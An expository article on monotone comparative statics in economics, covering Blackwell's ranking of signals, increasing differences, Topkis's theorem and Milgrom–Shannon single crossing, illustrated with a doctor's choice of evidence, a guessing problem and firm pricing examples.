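# Monotone comparative statics and the value of information: when a change in payoffs makes a more informative signal worth more

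## The question and the concepts it needs

Comparative statics, in economics, is the study of how a best choice changes when the conditions around it change, such as how much a firm produces when its costs fall. Monotone comparative statics is concerned only with the direction of the change. Its theorems give conditions under which the best choice can only rise, or only fall, as some parameter rises, and economists can apply them without calculating the choice itself. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for a set of solutions to move in this way, and applied it to firms, consumers, economic growth and games.

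The thing chosen can also be a source of evidence, such as a medical scan or a survey of a house. Most economic work on the value of evidence, beginning with the statistician David Blackwell around 1950, compares sources. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, instead compares decision problems, asking whether a change in a decision-maker's payoffs makes better evidence worth more to her and whether she will choose it.

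Whitmeyer's example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the insurer covers only a cast, so the doctor either casts the hand or does nothing. Then the insurer adds one treatment. If it adds surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced, any evidence is worth at least as much to the doctor as before. If it instead adds a course of exercises, which is better than nothing for a fracture but worse than rest for a sprain, some evidence can lose its value. A doctor who thought a sprain and a break equally likely used to gain from any evidence. Now weak evidence is useless to her, because the exercises remain the best option whatever it shows. Giving people more options can therefore make evidence more or less valuable.

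The phrase "information becomes more valuable" covers three different claims:

- **Every signal is worth more than before.** The decision-maker compares having a given source of evidence with having none, and the gain is larger under the new payoffs.
- **Each step to a more informative signal is worth more.** Here she already has some evidence and compares it with something better. This is an instance of increasing differences, with the signal as the choice and the payoffs as the parameter.
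- **She chooses a more informative signal.** This claim is about behaviour, and it depends on what signals cost and on which ones are available.

If a change in payoffs makes every step to a more informative signal worth more, then it makes every signal worth more, since any signal is a step up from no evidence. The converse can fail for a decision-maker with one particular starting belief, as in the numerical example below.

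### States, signals and posteriors

The *state* is the unknown fact, one of a finite list of possibilities. The *prior* is the decision-maker's belief before any evidence arrives, a probability for each state. A *signal* is a source of evidence that produces its possible results with known probabilities in each state. The *posterior* is her belief after she sees a result and updates the prior by Bayes's rule.

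Suppose states A and B are equally likely, and a test always reads "a" in state A but in state B reads "a" 30% of the time and "b" 70% of the time. A reading of "b" proves the state is B, so the probability of A falls to 0. A reading of "a" has probability 0.65 overall and raises the probability of A to 0.5/0.65, about 0.77. Before the test, the decision maker does not know which posterior probability of A she will hold, but she knows that the average is 0.65 × 0.77 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.5, the prior.

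This holds for every signal. Write P(ω, s) for the probability that the state is ω and the result is s. The posterior probability of ω after s is P(ω, s)/P(s). Weight each posterior by the probability P(s) of its result and add up:

Σₛ P(s) · P(ω, s)/P(s) = Σₛ P(ω, s) = P(ω).

If someone expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she would already have reason to hold the higher belief.

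Averaging to the prior is also the only restriction that Bayes's rule places on posteriors, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Sarver (2023) proves this in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* by constructing a signal for any finite list of posteriors pₛ with probabilities μₛ. The prior P is the average of the posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, and the signal produces result s in state ω with probability μₛ pₛ(ω)/P(ω). Bayes's rule then returns exactly the posteriors on the list. So for a given prior, one can describe a signal by the distribution of posteriors it produces. Two laboratories with different equipment offer the same signal, for any purpose that depends only on the state, if their posteriors have the same distribution.

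### The value function and the value of a signal

A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a payoff u(a, ω) for each action a in each state ω. At a belief p, the decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and the *value function* V records what she gets:

V(p) = maxₐ Σ_ω p(ω) u(a, ω).

For any one action, the expected payoff is linear in p because it is a sum of fixed payoffs weighted by the probabilities. V is the maximum of these linear functions at each p, so it is convex. To check this directly, let p = λp′ + (1 − λ)p″ be a mixture of two beliefs, and let a* be the best action at p. By linearity, V(p) equals λ times the expected payoff of a* at p′ plus (1 − λ) times its expected payoff at p″. She can also choose a* at p′ and at p″, so V(p′) and V(p″) are at least as high as the expected payoffs of a* at those beliefs. Hence V(p) ≤ λV(p′) + (1 − λ)V(p″).

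The *value of a signal* is the expected value of V at the posterior minus V at the prior. This value is never negative, as De Lara (2026) notes in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, because V is convex and the posteriors average to the prior. The decision maker can always ignore the signal, so receiving it cannot lower her expected payoff. The value does not account for any money she pays for the signal.

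The simplest useful case comes from Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. There are two equally likely states, and the decision-maker guesses which one is true. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong guess 0. If p is the probability of state A, guessing A pays p on average and guessing B pays 1 − p, so

V(p) = max(p, 1 − p).

The graph is a V with its lowest point at p = 1/2, where her best expected payoff is 0.5. A signal of accuracy q > 1/2 names the true state with probability q, whichever state that is. After she sees the signal, her posterior is q or 1 − q with equal chance. In both cases she follows the signal and expects a payoff of q, so the signal is worth q − 1/2. A signal of accuracy 0.75 is worth 0.25 and one of accuracy 0.9 is worth 0.4. The *incremental value* of replacing the first with the second is 0.15.

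These values assume the even prior. Suppose instead that she starts out 80% sure of A. A signal of accuracy 0.75 then moves her up to about 92% or down to about 57%, and she guesses A either way. A signal has value only if V bends somewhere in the range over which it moves her beliefs. V is a straight line between 57% and 92%, so this signal is worth nothing to her, even though it changes her beliefs.

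### When one signal is more informative than another

Accuracy ranks the two signals in the guessing example, but most signals cannot be described by a single number, so the general comparison uses the spread of posteriors. One signal is *more informative* than another if its posteriors are a *mean-preserving spread* of the other's, meaning that one can split each posterior of the less informative signal into several beliefs whose average is that posterior. By this definition, the signal of accuracy 0.9 is more informative than the one of accuracy 0.75. The posterior 0.75 splits into 0.9 with probability 13/16 and 0.1 with probability 3/16, which average to 0.75. The posterior 0.25 splits symmetrically.

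Sarver also interprets the same fractions another way for symmetric signals of this kind. If someone sees the result of the more accurate signal, reports it truthfully with probability 13/16 and reverses it otherwise, her report is correct 75% of the time in either state. The less informative signal is therefore the more accurate one with noise added, which economists call a garbling.

Blackwell's theorem connects these ideas to payoffs. In the form that matters most for comparing decision problems, it reads:

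> A signal is more informative than another exactly when it gives every convex function of beliefs at least as high an expectation.

It is easy to show that every decision-maker weakly prefers the more informative signal, because splitting a belief into several with the same average never lowers the expectation of a convex function, and every value function is convex. Conversely, the maximum of finitely many linear functions is the value function of someone with that many actions, and such maxima can approximate any continuous convex function as closely as one likes. One signal therefore gives at least as high an expectation as another for every convex function exactly when every possible decision-maker weakly prefers it.

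The hard direction is proving that unanimous preference implies a spread or a garbling. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) credited the convex-function criterion to H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman, proved the hard direction for two states, and left the general case open. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) gave a new proof without that restriction. Liang gives a short proof for the finite case. If signal A is not a garbling of signal B, then A makes possible some plan of action that is impossible with B. A separating hyperplane (a flat surface with that plan on one side and all the plans possible with B on the other) then gives payoffs under which A does strictly better.

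Checking the ranking at one prior is enough if that prior gives every state a positive probability. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) show this in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* by rescaling the payoffs. A decision-maker with prior q makes the same choices as one with prior p whose payoffs in each state are multiplied by q/p.

A more informative signal need not be worth more to a given person. In the guessing example, suppose the decision-maker sees two independent results from the signal of accuracy 0.75 instead of one. If they agree, which happens with probability 5/8, she is 90% sure; if they conflict, she is back at one half. Her expected payoff is 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as with one result. The second result is therefore worth nothing to her, although it adds information that some other decision-makers would pay for.

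Many pairs of signals can't be ranked by informativeness. One such pair is the earlier test that can prove B and a mirror-image test that can prove A, which always reads "b" in state B and reads "a" 70% of the time in state A. Sarver uses this pair to show that neither signal need be more informative than the other. For two states and tests with two results each, Blackwell's 1951 paper has a quick check that the more informative test is the one whose posteriors span a range containing the other's. Here the ranges are 0 to 0.77 and 0.23 to 1, so neither contains the other.

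In the guessing problem, both tests happen to be worth 0.35. But someone who can either stay out for 0 or act, gaining 1 in state A and losing 9 in state B, will act only when she is at least 90% sure of A. The test that can prove A is worth 0.35 to her, and the other is worth nothing. If the states swap roles, the preference reverses. With three states, rankings can also be fragile. Blackwell gave an experiment for which an arbitrarily small change can remove its advantage over any experiment ranked below it.

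### Partial orders, lattices and sets of choices

An order that leaves some pairs unranked is a *partial order*. Everything must still rank at least as high as itself, and two different things cannot each rank at least as high as the other. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x must rank at least as high as z. The standard example is pairs of numbers, where one pair is higher than another if neither of its entries is smaller than the corresponding entry and at least one is larger, so (2, 3) is higher than (1, 3), while (1, 3) and (2, 1) are unranked.

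Two unranked elements may still have a least upper bound, called their *join*, and a greatest lower bound, called their *meet*. The join of (1, 3) and (2, 1) is (2, 3), which takes the larger number in each position, and their meet is (1, 1), which takes the smaller. A *lattice* is a partially ordered set in which every two elements have a join and a meet in the set. The set containing only (1, 3) and (2, 1) is not a lattice, but adding (2, 3) and (1, 1) makes it one.

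The two unranked tests also have a join and a meet. The join is a signal that proves A with probability 0.35, proves B with probability 0.35, and otherwise leaves her at the prior. Merging its "nothing learned" outcome with its proof of A gives the test that can prove B, and merging that outcome with the proof of B gives the other test. The meet is a symmetric signal of accuracy 10/13, about 0.77. Bertschinger and Rauh show that when there are two states, signals ordered by informativeness form a lattice, so every pair has a join and a meet, but that with more than two states they do not form one. The classical theorems of monotone comparative statics assume that the choices form a lattice, so the failure with more than two states limits how directly one can apply them to signals.

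Because the order is partial, a change in payoffs can lead a decision-maker to choose a different signal that is neither more nor less informative. This happens, for example, if she switches from the test that can prove B to the test that can prove A. Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, therefore split the problem in two. They first ask which payoff changes keep her from choosing a strictly less informative signal, and then what further restriction on payoffs guarantees a more informative one. Whitmeyer's definition of "not less information acquisition" is of the first, weaker kind. It requires that for every optimal signal before the change, there is an optimal signal after it that is not strictly less informative.

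A best choice need not be unique, so we must compare sets of best choices. The usual tool is the *strong set order*. A set Z is higher than a set Y if, for any y in Y and z in Z, the meet of y and z belongs to Y and their join belongs to Z. For numbers, the meet is the smaller of the two and the join is the larger. The interval from 2 to 5 is higher than the interval from 1 to 3. But {2, 4} is not higher than {1, 3}, because if y = 3 and z = 2, the smaller number, 2, is not in {1, 3}. This may seem strict, since both the lowest and the highest element went up. Curello and Sinander use a weaker order, in which {2, 4} is higher than {1, 3}. In their order, Z is higher than Y if every element of Y has an element of Z at least as high, and every element of Z has an element of Y at least as low.

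### Why the three claims come apart

A variant of the guessing problem shows that all signals can become more valuable even as moving from one signal to a more informative one becomes less valuable. The two states are still equally likely. Under the old payoffs, a correct guess pays 2 and a wrong one pays 0, but the decision-maker can also decline to guess and take 1.6 for certain. Under the new payoffs, there is no certain option and a correct guess pays 1, as in the base example.

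| Payoffs | Value of accuracy 0.75 | Value of accuracy 0.9 | Incremental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 2 for a correct guess, or 1.6 for certain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New: 1 for a correct guess | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

Under the old payoffs she needs to be 80% sure before guessing beats the certain 1.6, so the weaker signal never changes her choice, but under the new payoffs it does. Every signal, symmetric or not, is worth at least as much to her as before, because the new value function minus the old one is lowest at the even prior, and spreading her beliefs away from that prior cannot lower the expected difference. Yet the step from the 0.75 signal to the 0.9 signal is worth a quarter less than before. If she gets the weaker signal free and can buy the stronger one for 0.17, she buys it under the old payoffs but not under the new ones.

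The problem doesn't show up at an even prior. If she starts out 80% sure of A, the signal of accuracy 0.75 is worth 0.16 under the old payoffs and nothing under the new ones. Whitmeyer's definition of a greater value for information rules out this change because it covers all priors. The changes that raise the value of every signal at every prior are exactly those that add a convex function of beliefs to V, so they also raise the value of every step.

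## Showing that a choice rises with a parameter

In the last example, the decision-maker stopped buying the better signal because the step up to it gained her only 0.15 instead of 0.2. Monotone comparative statics rests on this kind of comparison, whether the choice is a signal, a quantity or a price. Write f(x, t) for the payoff from choice x when the parameter is t. The gain from moving up from x to a higher choice x′ is then

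Δ(t) = f(x′, t) − f(x, t).

The payoff has *increasing differences* if, for every such pair of choices, Δ(t′) ≥ Δ(t) whenever t′ is higher than t. The gain may be negative at both parameter values, but it must not fall as the parameter rises.

A firm that sells q units at price p and has costs of q² earns a profit of pq − q². Going from 2 units to 3 brings in p and costs an extra 9 − 4 = 5, so profit changes by p − 5, which is −1 at a price of 4 and +1 at a price of 6. More generally, going from q to a larger q′ changes profit by p(q′ − q) − (q′² − q²), which rises with p because q′ − q is positive. Profit therefore has increasing differences in quantity and price. Since pq − q² = p²/4 − (q − p/2)², profit is largest at q = p/2. When the price rises from 4 to 6, the firm raises its output from 2 to 3.

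If the choice and the parameter both vary continuously and f is smooth, increasing differences is equivalent to a condition on the cross-derivative:

∂²f/∂x∂t ≥ 0 everywhere.

The gain from x to x′ is the integral of the marginal payoff ∂f/∂x between them, so if the marginal payoff rises with t at every point, the gain does too. Conversely, if f has increasing differences, applying that condition to smaller and smaller steps shows that the marginal payoff rises with t. For the firm, the marginal payoff is p − 2q, which rises with p because the cross-derivative is 1.

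One derivative is often enough, as Sarver notes. An analyst who can differentiate f only in the parameter t can check that ∂f/∂t is at least as large at higher choices. This works even if the choices are discrete, such as three models of a machine. For the firm, ∂f/∂p = q, which rises with q.

When raising the parameter lowers the choice, the usual approach is to reverse the parameter's sign. *Lecture 5*, from a microeconomics course at the University of Wisconsin, gives the example of a firm that buys an amount z of one input at price w, turns it into output, and faces a demand curve of unknown shape. Its revenue depends only on z and its cost is wz, so the cross-derivative of profit is −1 in z and w, and +1 in z and −w. The firm therefore never buys more of the input when the input's price rises, whatever the demand curve and the technology.

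### The proof for a single number

Suppose the choices are numbers and f has increasing differences. Then the set of optimal choices rises with t in the strong set order.

To prove this, take t′ > t, let x be any optimal choice at t, and let x′ be any optimal choice at t′. If x ≤ x′, there is nothing to show. If x > x′, then

0 ≤ f(x, t) − f(x′, t) ≤ f(x, t′) − f(x′, t′) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because x is optimal at t. The second follows from increasing differences, applied to the step from x′ up to x. The third holds because x′ is optimal at t′. Since the chain begins and ends at zero, every inequality in it is an equality, so x and x′ give the same payoff at t and the same payoff at t′. Both choices are therefore optimal at both parameter values, as the strong set order requires when the choice from the lower parameter value is the larger one.

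So a unique optimum cannot fall as t rises, and when there are several optima, neither the largest nor the smallest can fall. If the gain from every upward step strictly rises with t, the middle inequality is strict, which rules out x > x′. Every optimal choice at the higher t is then at least as high as every optimal choice at the lower t.

Even so, the choice may not change. *Lecture 5* gives the example of a payoff equal to tx for x ≤ 0 and (t − 3)x for x > 0, where t is 1 or 2. The gain from any increase in x is strictly larger at t = 2 than at t = 1, but x = 0 is optimal in both cases because the payoff has a kink there.

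### What the analyst no longer has to assume

The older way to get such a result is the implicit function theorem. The analyst assumes that f is twice continuously differentiable and strictly concave in x, and that the optimum x*(t) lies in the interior of the set of choices. The marginal payoff is then zero at the optimum, and differentiating that equation with respect to t gives

x*′(t) = − (∂²f/∂x∂t) / (∂²f/∂x²).

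Concavity makes the denominator negative, so x* rises exactly when the cross-derivative at the optimum is positive or zero. Both methods depend on this same term. The implicit function theorem also gives how fast x* changes, which for the firm above is −1/(−2), or half a unit of output for each unit of price. The inequality proof gives only the direction, but it doesn't require derivatives, concavity, an interior solution or a unique optimum.

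Dropping concavity matters because the assumption is often about something irrelevant to the question. Sarver considers a monopolist whose profit is P(x)x − C(x, t), where P(x) is the price at which it can sell x units and a higher t lowers its marginal cost. One would expect it to produce more when t rises. The implicit function theorem gives this only if

xP″(x) + 2P′(x) − ∂²C/∂x² < 0,

which restricts the shape of the demand curve. Yet the parameter has no effect on demand, and the cross-derivative of profit involves costs alone. With increasing differences, the conclusion holds for any demand curve. The formula can also mislead if someone applies it without checking concavity. At a point where the marginal payoff is zero but the payoff curves upwards, the formula's sign is reversed, and an analyst might conclude that output falls. Such a point is a local minimum, so the firm would not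 choose it.

Fixed costs are a common reason for a payoff not to be concave. Suppose the firm with profit pq − q² must also pay 5 if it produces anything. At a price of 4 it would earn at most 4 − 5 = −1 by operating, so it produces nothing. At a price of 6 it produces 3 units and earns 9 − 5 = 4. Its output jumps at a price of √20, about 4.47, where producing nothing and producing about 2.24 units are equally good. The implicit function theorem does not apply at the jump, because x* has no derivative there. Increasing differences still holds, because moving from q to q′ gains p(q′ − q) minus a cost difference that does not depend on p. *Lecture 5* makes the same point for every cost function c(q), convex or not. If the fixed cost itself varies with t, Sarver's condition for a rising choice is that neither the fixed cost nor the marginal cost rises with t.

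### Choices with several components

Many choices have several parts. A firm chooses how much capital and labour to use, and a change in conditions might lead it to use more of one and less of the other.

When a choice has several parts, one can sometimes simplify the problem by optimising over all but one of them first. Let C(x) be the lowest cost at which a firm can produce x units with any mix of inputs. At price p, its profit is px − C(x), which has increasing differences in x and p, so its output rises with the price whatever its technology. The value function V is constructed in the same way. It gives the expected payoff from the best action at each belief, so only the choice of signal remains.

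To find out what happens to the inputs themselves, one needs to know how they interact. A payoff is *supermodular* in the choice if, for any two choices x and x′,

f(x ∨ x′, t) + f(x ∧ x′, t) ≥ f(x, t) + f(x′, t),

where x ∨ x′ is their join and x ∧ x′ their meet. Consider a choice with two components, each either 0 or 1. For the choices (1, 0) and (0, 1), the join is (1, 1) and the meet is (0, 0), and the condition becomes

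f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) − f(0, 0).

Economists call two components of a choice complements if raising one is worth at least as much when the other is higher. If each component can take any value in its own set of numbers, regardless of the others, f is supermodular exactly when it has increasing differences in every pair of components. For a smooth payoff, this means the cross-derivative of every pair is at least zero. A payoff that depends on one number is always supermodular in it, because the join and meet of two numbers are the numbers themselves.

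Donald Topkis published the general result in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978). A function is submodular if its negative is supermodular, so minimising a submodular function is the same as maximising its supermodular negative.

> **Topkis's theorem.** Suppose the choices form a lattice, and the payoff is supermodular in the choice and has increasing differences in the choice and the parameter. Then the set of optimal choices rises with the parameter in the strong set order.

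The proof adds one link to the earlier chain. Take t′ > t, let x be optimal at t, and let x′ be optimal at t′. Then:

0 ≤ f(x, t) − f(x ∧ x′, t)  (x is optimal at t)

 ≤ f(x ∨ x′, t) − f(x′, t)  (supermodularity)

 ≤ f(x ∨ x′, t′) − f(x′, t′)  (increasing differences)

 ≤ 0.  (x′ is optimal at t′)

By supermodularity, moving from x′ up to the join raises the payoff by at least as much as moving from the meet up to x. Increasing differences applies to the move from x′ to the join because the join is at least as high as x′. Again every expression in the chain must equal zero, so the meet does as well as x at the low parameter t, and the join does as well as x′ at the high parameter t′. The meet is therefore optimal at t and the join is optimal at t′, as the definition of the strong set order requires.

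The theorem does not require the parameter's components to complement each other. The decision-maker takes them as given, so only their interaction with her choice matters.

For the firm with two inputs, let F(k, l) be its output from capital k and labour l, and let its profit be pF(k, l) − rk − wl. If more capital makes extra labour more productive, profit is supermodular in k and l. If more of either input also raises output, profit has increasing differences between the inputs and each of p, −r and −w. The firm therefore uses more of both inputs when the price of its product rises, and less of both when wages rise. A higher wage leads the firm to cut labour, which makes capital less productive. The firm then cuts capital too, which in turn makes labour less productive. Amir and Rietzke (2025) explain in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* that increasing differences, or its weaker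 ordinal version, gives the direct effect of the parameter on each component of the choice, and supermodularity ensures that the indirect effects through the other components work in the same direction.

The set of choices must also be a lattice, which an ordinary budget set is not. A consumer with 2 to spend on two goods that each cost 1 can afford (2, 0) or (0, 2), but not their join (2, 2), which costs 4. *Lecture 5* notes that the theorem therefore does not apply to such sets, and recommends rectangular or grid-shaped choice sets.

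Topkis's theorem also applies to decisions that repeat over time, but its conditions are harder to check because the payoff includes the value of acting optimally in the future. *Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) computes this future value by iteration. Under the paper's assumptions, each iteration preserves increasing differences, and so does the limit. The best current action therefore rises with the parameter, by Topkis's theorem.

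### Why supermodularity is needed

When raising one component of a choice reduces the gain from raising another, increasing differences with the parameter do not guarantee that every component rises with it. Suppose each of two components is either 0 or 1, and a change in the parameter adds 2 to the payoff whenever the first component is 1.

| Choice | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|
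| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The change makes every upward step worth at least as much as before, so increasing differences holds. But the optimum moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which is not higher than (0, 1). The decision-maker raises the first component because doing so is now worth more, then lowers the second because setting both to 1 gives a low payoff.

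The proof fails at the supermodularity step, which requires the gain from moving from x′ to the join to be at least as large as the gain from moving from the meet to x. Take x = (0, 1) and x′ = (1, 0), so the meet is (0, 0) and the join is (1, 1). Before the change, moving from x′ to the join loses 0.5, while moving from the meet to x gains 2.

Nothing here depends on the choices being all-or-nothing. Sarver gives the smooth payoff

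3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y²,

in which a higher t raises the marginal payoff of both x and y. For t between 2/5 and 4, the optimum is x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6. When t goes from 1 to 2, x rises from 0.5 to about 1.33 and y falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. The cause is the term −(x + y)², which makes the cross-derivative between x and y equal to −2. Sarver imagines two managers of one firm who each set one of the variables and keep responding to the other's latest decision. Both raise their variable at first, then both cut back because the other has raised theirs, and so on. Nobody can tell from the signs alone where the process will end.

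An analyst who wants to compare only two situations can manage with less. Amir and Rietzke show that neither payoff has to be supermodular if some supermodular function lies between them. Let f₀ and f₁ be the payoffs in the two situations, and let h be a supermodular function such that every upward step gains at least as much under h as under f₀, and at least as much under f₁ as under h. If x is optimal under f₀ and x′ is optimal under f₁, then

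0 ≤ f₀(x) − f₀(x ∧ x′) ≤ h(x) − h(x ∧ x′) ≤ h(x ∨ x′) − h(x′) ≤ f₁(x ∨ x′) − f₁(x′) ≤ 0,

and the conclusion follows as before. One of their applications compares a tax with a subsidy. If the payoff without any policy is supermodular, and the amount taxed or subsidised rises with each component of the choice, then the optimal choices are higher under the subsidy than under the tax. The payoff without a policy serves as h, so it does not matter how the components interact in the tax or the subsidy.

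No such function exists for the payoffs in the table. Both before and after the parameter changes, the gain from raising the second component is 2 when the first is 0 and −0.5 when the first is 1. Any function in between would need the same two gains, so it would not be supermodular.

### When the rest of the payoff is unknown

When the analyst knows the payoff completely, increasing differences is sufficient but not necessary to ensure that the choice does not fall as the parameter rises. Suppose there are two choices, and the higher one yields 5 more than the lower at the low parameter but only 3 more at the high parameter. Increasing differences fails, yet the decision-maker picks the higher choice both times. Single crossing, a weaker condition that depends only on how payoffs rank, holds in this case.

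Now suppose the higher choice also costs 4 more. At the low parameter, it still raises the net payoff by 5 − 4 = 1, but at the high parameter it lowers the net payoff by 1, so the best choice falls as the parameter rises. Someone who did not know the cost could not have ruled this out.

In general, let the full payoff be f(x, t) + g(x), where g is an unknown function of the choice that does not depend on the parameter. Increasing differences is unaffected by g, because g(x′) − g(x) appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. If f has increasing differences, so does f + g for every g. There is also a converse:

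> If the optimal choice must rise with the parameter whatever function g(x) is added to the payoff, then f has increasing differences.

The proof starts from a violation of increasing differences and constructs a g that makes the choice fall as the parameter rises. Suppose that, for some choices x < x′, the gain Δ from moving from x to x′ is smaller at a parameter value t′ than at a lower value t. Pick a number k strictly between Δ(t′) and Δ(t), and let g(x) = 0 and g(x′) = −k. Adding g to the payoff reduces the gain from moving to x′ by k, so x′ is strictly better than x at t, where Δ exceeds k, and strictly worse at t′, where Δ is less than k.

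It remains to keep the decision-maker from choosing anything else. Let m be the smaller of f(x, t) and f(x, t′). For every other choice y, set

g(y) = m − 1 − max{f(y, t), f(y, t′)}.

The payoff from y, including g(y), is then at most m − 1 at either parameter value, which is less than the payoff from x. So x′ is the only optimal choice at t, and x is the only optimal choice at t′. The choice falls when the parameter rises, which contradicts the assumption.

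The purchase that the decision-maker gave up in the guessing example was a case of this, with the price of 0.17 as k.

The function g can also be an ordinary linear price. Sarver proves that if x is a number and the decision-maker pays px for it, then f(x, t) − px satisfies single crossing for every p exactly when f has increasing differences. If f violates increasing differences, single crossing fails at any price per unit strictly between the two gains, each divided by x′ − x. If f never falls as x rises, only prices of zero or more need to be checked. But a linear price cannot make all the other choices unattractive, so Sarver's corresponding result about optimal choices requires them to rise for every set of available choices as well as for every price.

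The two-point construction uses no joins or meets, so it applies to any partially ordered set of choices, including signals about three or more states, which do not form a lattice. In such a set, however, increasing differences guarantees something weaker than a rise in the optimal choice. The table's first column of payoffs can serve as the function g, with the parameter adding t times the first component, yet the new optimum was neither higher nor lower than the old one.

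Increasing differences does guarantee, for every g, that the choice does not strictly fall. Suppose x is optimal at t and every optimal choice at t′ is strictly lower than x. Let x′ be one of those choices. Since x is above x′, the chain of inequalities for a single number applies to this pair and shows that x is also optimal at t′. This contradicts the assumption that every optimal choice at t′ is strictly lower than x. Conversely, the two-point construction produces a strict fall whenever increasing differences fails. So, if optimal choices exist, increasing differences is necessary and sufficient for ruling out strict falls under every g.

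Knowing something about the cost g can weaken the requirement. For example, if g is the cost of moving away from an existing choice and meets a mild monotonicity condition, single crossing and the ordinal version of supermodularity are enough for some optimal choice to be at least as high as the existing one. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (2022) proves this result.

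For someone choosing a signal, −g(x) is the cost of signal x. A doctor's cost of a scan may include her time and the patient's discomfort as well as the fee, and an outside observer rarely knows the total. The observer can be sure that a change in payoffs will not lead the doctor to a strictly less informative signal, whatever the signals cost, only if the change does not reduce the gain from switching from any signal to a more informative one.

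## Using only the ranking of payoffs: single crossing and weaker tests

Increasing differences can fail even when the best choice does not fall as the parameter rises. Suppose a firm has no production costs and sells t(10 − P) units at price P, where t is the size of its market. Its profit is tP(10 − P), so the best price is 5 for every t. But raising the price from 5 to 6 reduces profit by 1 when t = 1 and by 2 when t = 2. The gain from raising the price therefore falls as t rises, which violates increasing differences. The firm's choice depends only on how prices rank by profit, and a larger market leaves that ranking unchanged because it multiplies every profit by the same number.

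One remedy is to rescale the payoff. Replacing profit by its logarithm leaves the ranking of prices unchanged, and log profit is log t + log P + log(10 − P). The gain in log profit from raising the price doesn't depend on t, so increasing differences holds. But a suitable rescaling can be hard to find. Milgrom and Shannon's conditions don't require one, because no increasing rescaling of the payoff changes whether they hold.

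### Single crossing and quasisupermodularity

A payoff f(x, t) has *single crossing* if, for any choices x′ > x and any parameter values t′ > t, both of these hold:

- **Weak part:** if f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t), then f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′).
- **Strict part:** if f(x′, t) > f(x, t), then f(x′, t′) > f(x, t′).

As t rises, the gain from the higher choice can go from negative to positive but not back, so it crosses zero at most once. Increasing differences implies single crossing, because a gain that never falls cannot turn negative after being positive. In the pricing example, the gain from raising the price from 5 to 6 is −t, which never crosses zero.

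Single crossing needs both its weak and strict parts because of ties. Suppose there are only two choices, x < x′, and x′ is strictly better at t but ties with x at t′ > t. The weak part holds and the strict part fails. The set of optimal choices goes from {x′} to {x, x′}, which is not a rise in the strong set order because x was not optimal at t. If instead the choices tie at t and x is strictly better at t′, the weak part fails and the optimal set shrinks from {x, x′} to {x}. Kukushkin (2009), in *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, matches the two parts of single crossing to the two halves of the strong set order. When x′ is optimal at t and x is optimal at t′, the strict part implies that x is also optimal at t, and the weak part implies that x′ is also optimal at t′.

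Supermodularity has a similar counterpart. A payoff is *quasisupermodular* if, for any two choices x and x′,

f(x) ≥ f(x ∧ x′) implies f(x ∨ x′) ≥ f(x′),

and the same holds with both inequalities strict. When a choice has two components, this means that if raising one component pays while the other is low, it still pays when the other is high. It may pay less. Take a payoff of 0 from (0, 0), 3 from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and 4 from (1, 1). Raising a component adds 3 if the other is 0 and only 1 if the other is 1, so the payoff is not supermodular. It is quasisupermodular, because both gains are positive.

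### The Monotonicity Theorem

Milgrom and Shannon's main result replaces the two conditions in Topkis's theorem with these two, and also allows the set of feasible choices to change.

> **Monotonicity Theorem.** Suppose the choices form a lattice. The payoff is quasisupermodular in the choice and satisfies single crossing in the choice and the parameter if and only if the set of optimal choices rises in the strong set order whenever the parameter or the feasible set rises.

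To prove sufficiency, take t′ > t, let x be optimal at t and let x′ be optimal at t′. If the feasible set has also risen in the strong set order, the meet x ∧ x′ was feasible before the change and the join x ∨ x′ is feasible after it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Since x is optimal at t, f(x, t) ≥ f(x ∧ x′, t).
2. By quasisupermodularity, f(x ∨ x′, t) ≥ f(x′, t).
3. By single crossing, f(x ∨ x′, t′) ≥ f(x′, t′).

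Since x′ is optimal at t′, the join is optimal there too. If the first inequality were strict, the strict parts of the two conditions would make the other two inequalities strict, and x′ would not be optimal at t′. So x and the meet give the same payoff at t, and the meet is optimal at t. Unlike the proof of Topkis's theorem, this proof does not compare the sizes of two gains.

Whether single crossing is necessary depends on which feasible sets the analyst wants to cover, and Amir and Rietzke separate necessity into two claims. If optimal choices rise with the parameter for every fixed feasible set, then single crossing must hold. To see this, let the feasible set contain only x and a higher choice x′. Any violation of single crossing then produces either one of the two failures with ties described above or an outright switch from x′ to x as the parameter rises.

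Quasisupermodularity, by contrast, is necessary for the optimal choices to rise with the feasible set when the payoff stays the same. The feasible set {x′, x ∨ x′} is higher than {x ∧ x′, x}. If x is optimal in the lower set and the optimal choices rise in the strong set order, x′ can be optimal in the higher set only if x ∨ x′ is too, so f(x ∨ x′) ≥ f(x′). The same reasoning applied to the meet gives the strict part of the definition.

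A player in a game often has the same options whatever the others do. This second argument then does not apply, and the player's best responses may rise without quasisupermodularity. Kukushkin finds that the condition is still necessary in one sense when the feasible set never changes. If a payoff is not quasisupermodular, one can pair it with another payoff so that single crossing holds between the two, but the optimal choices from some feasible set of at most four elements do not rise.

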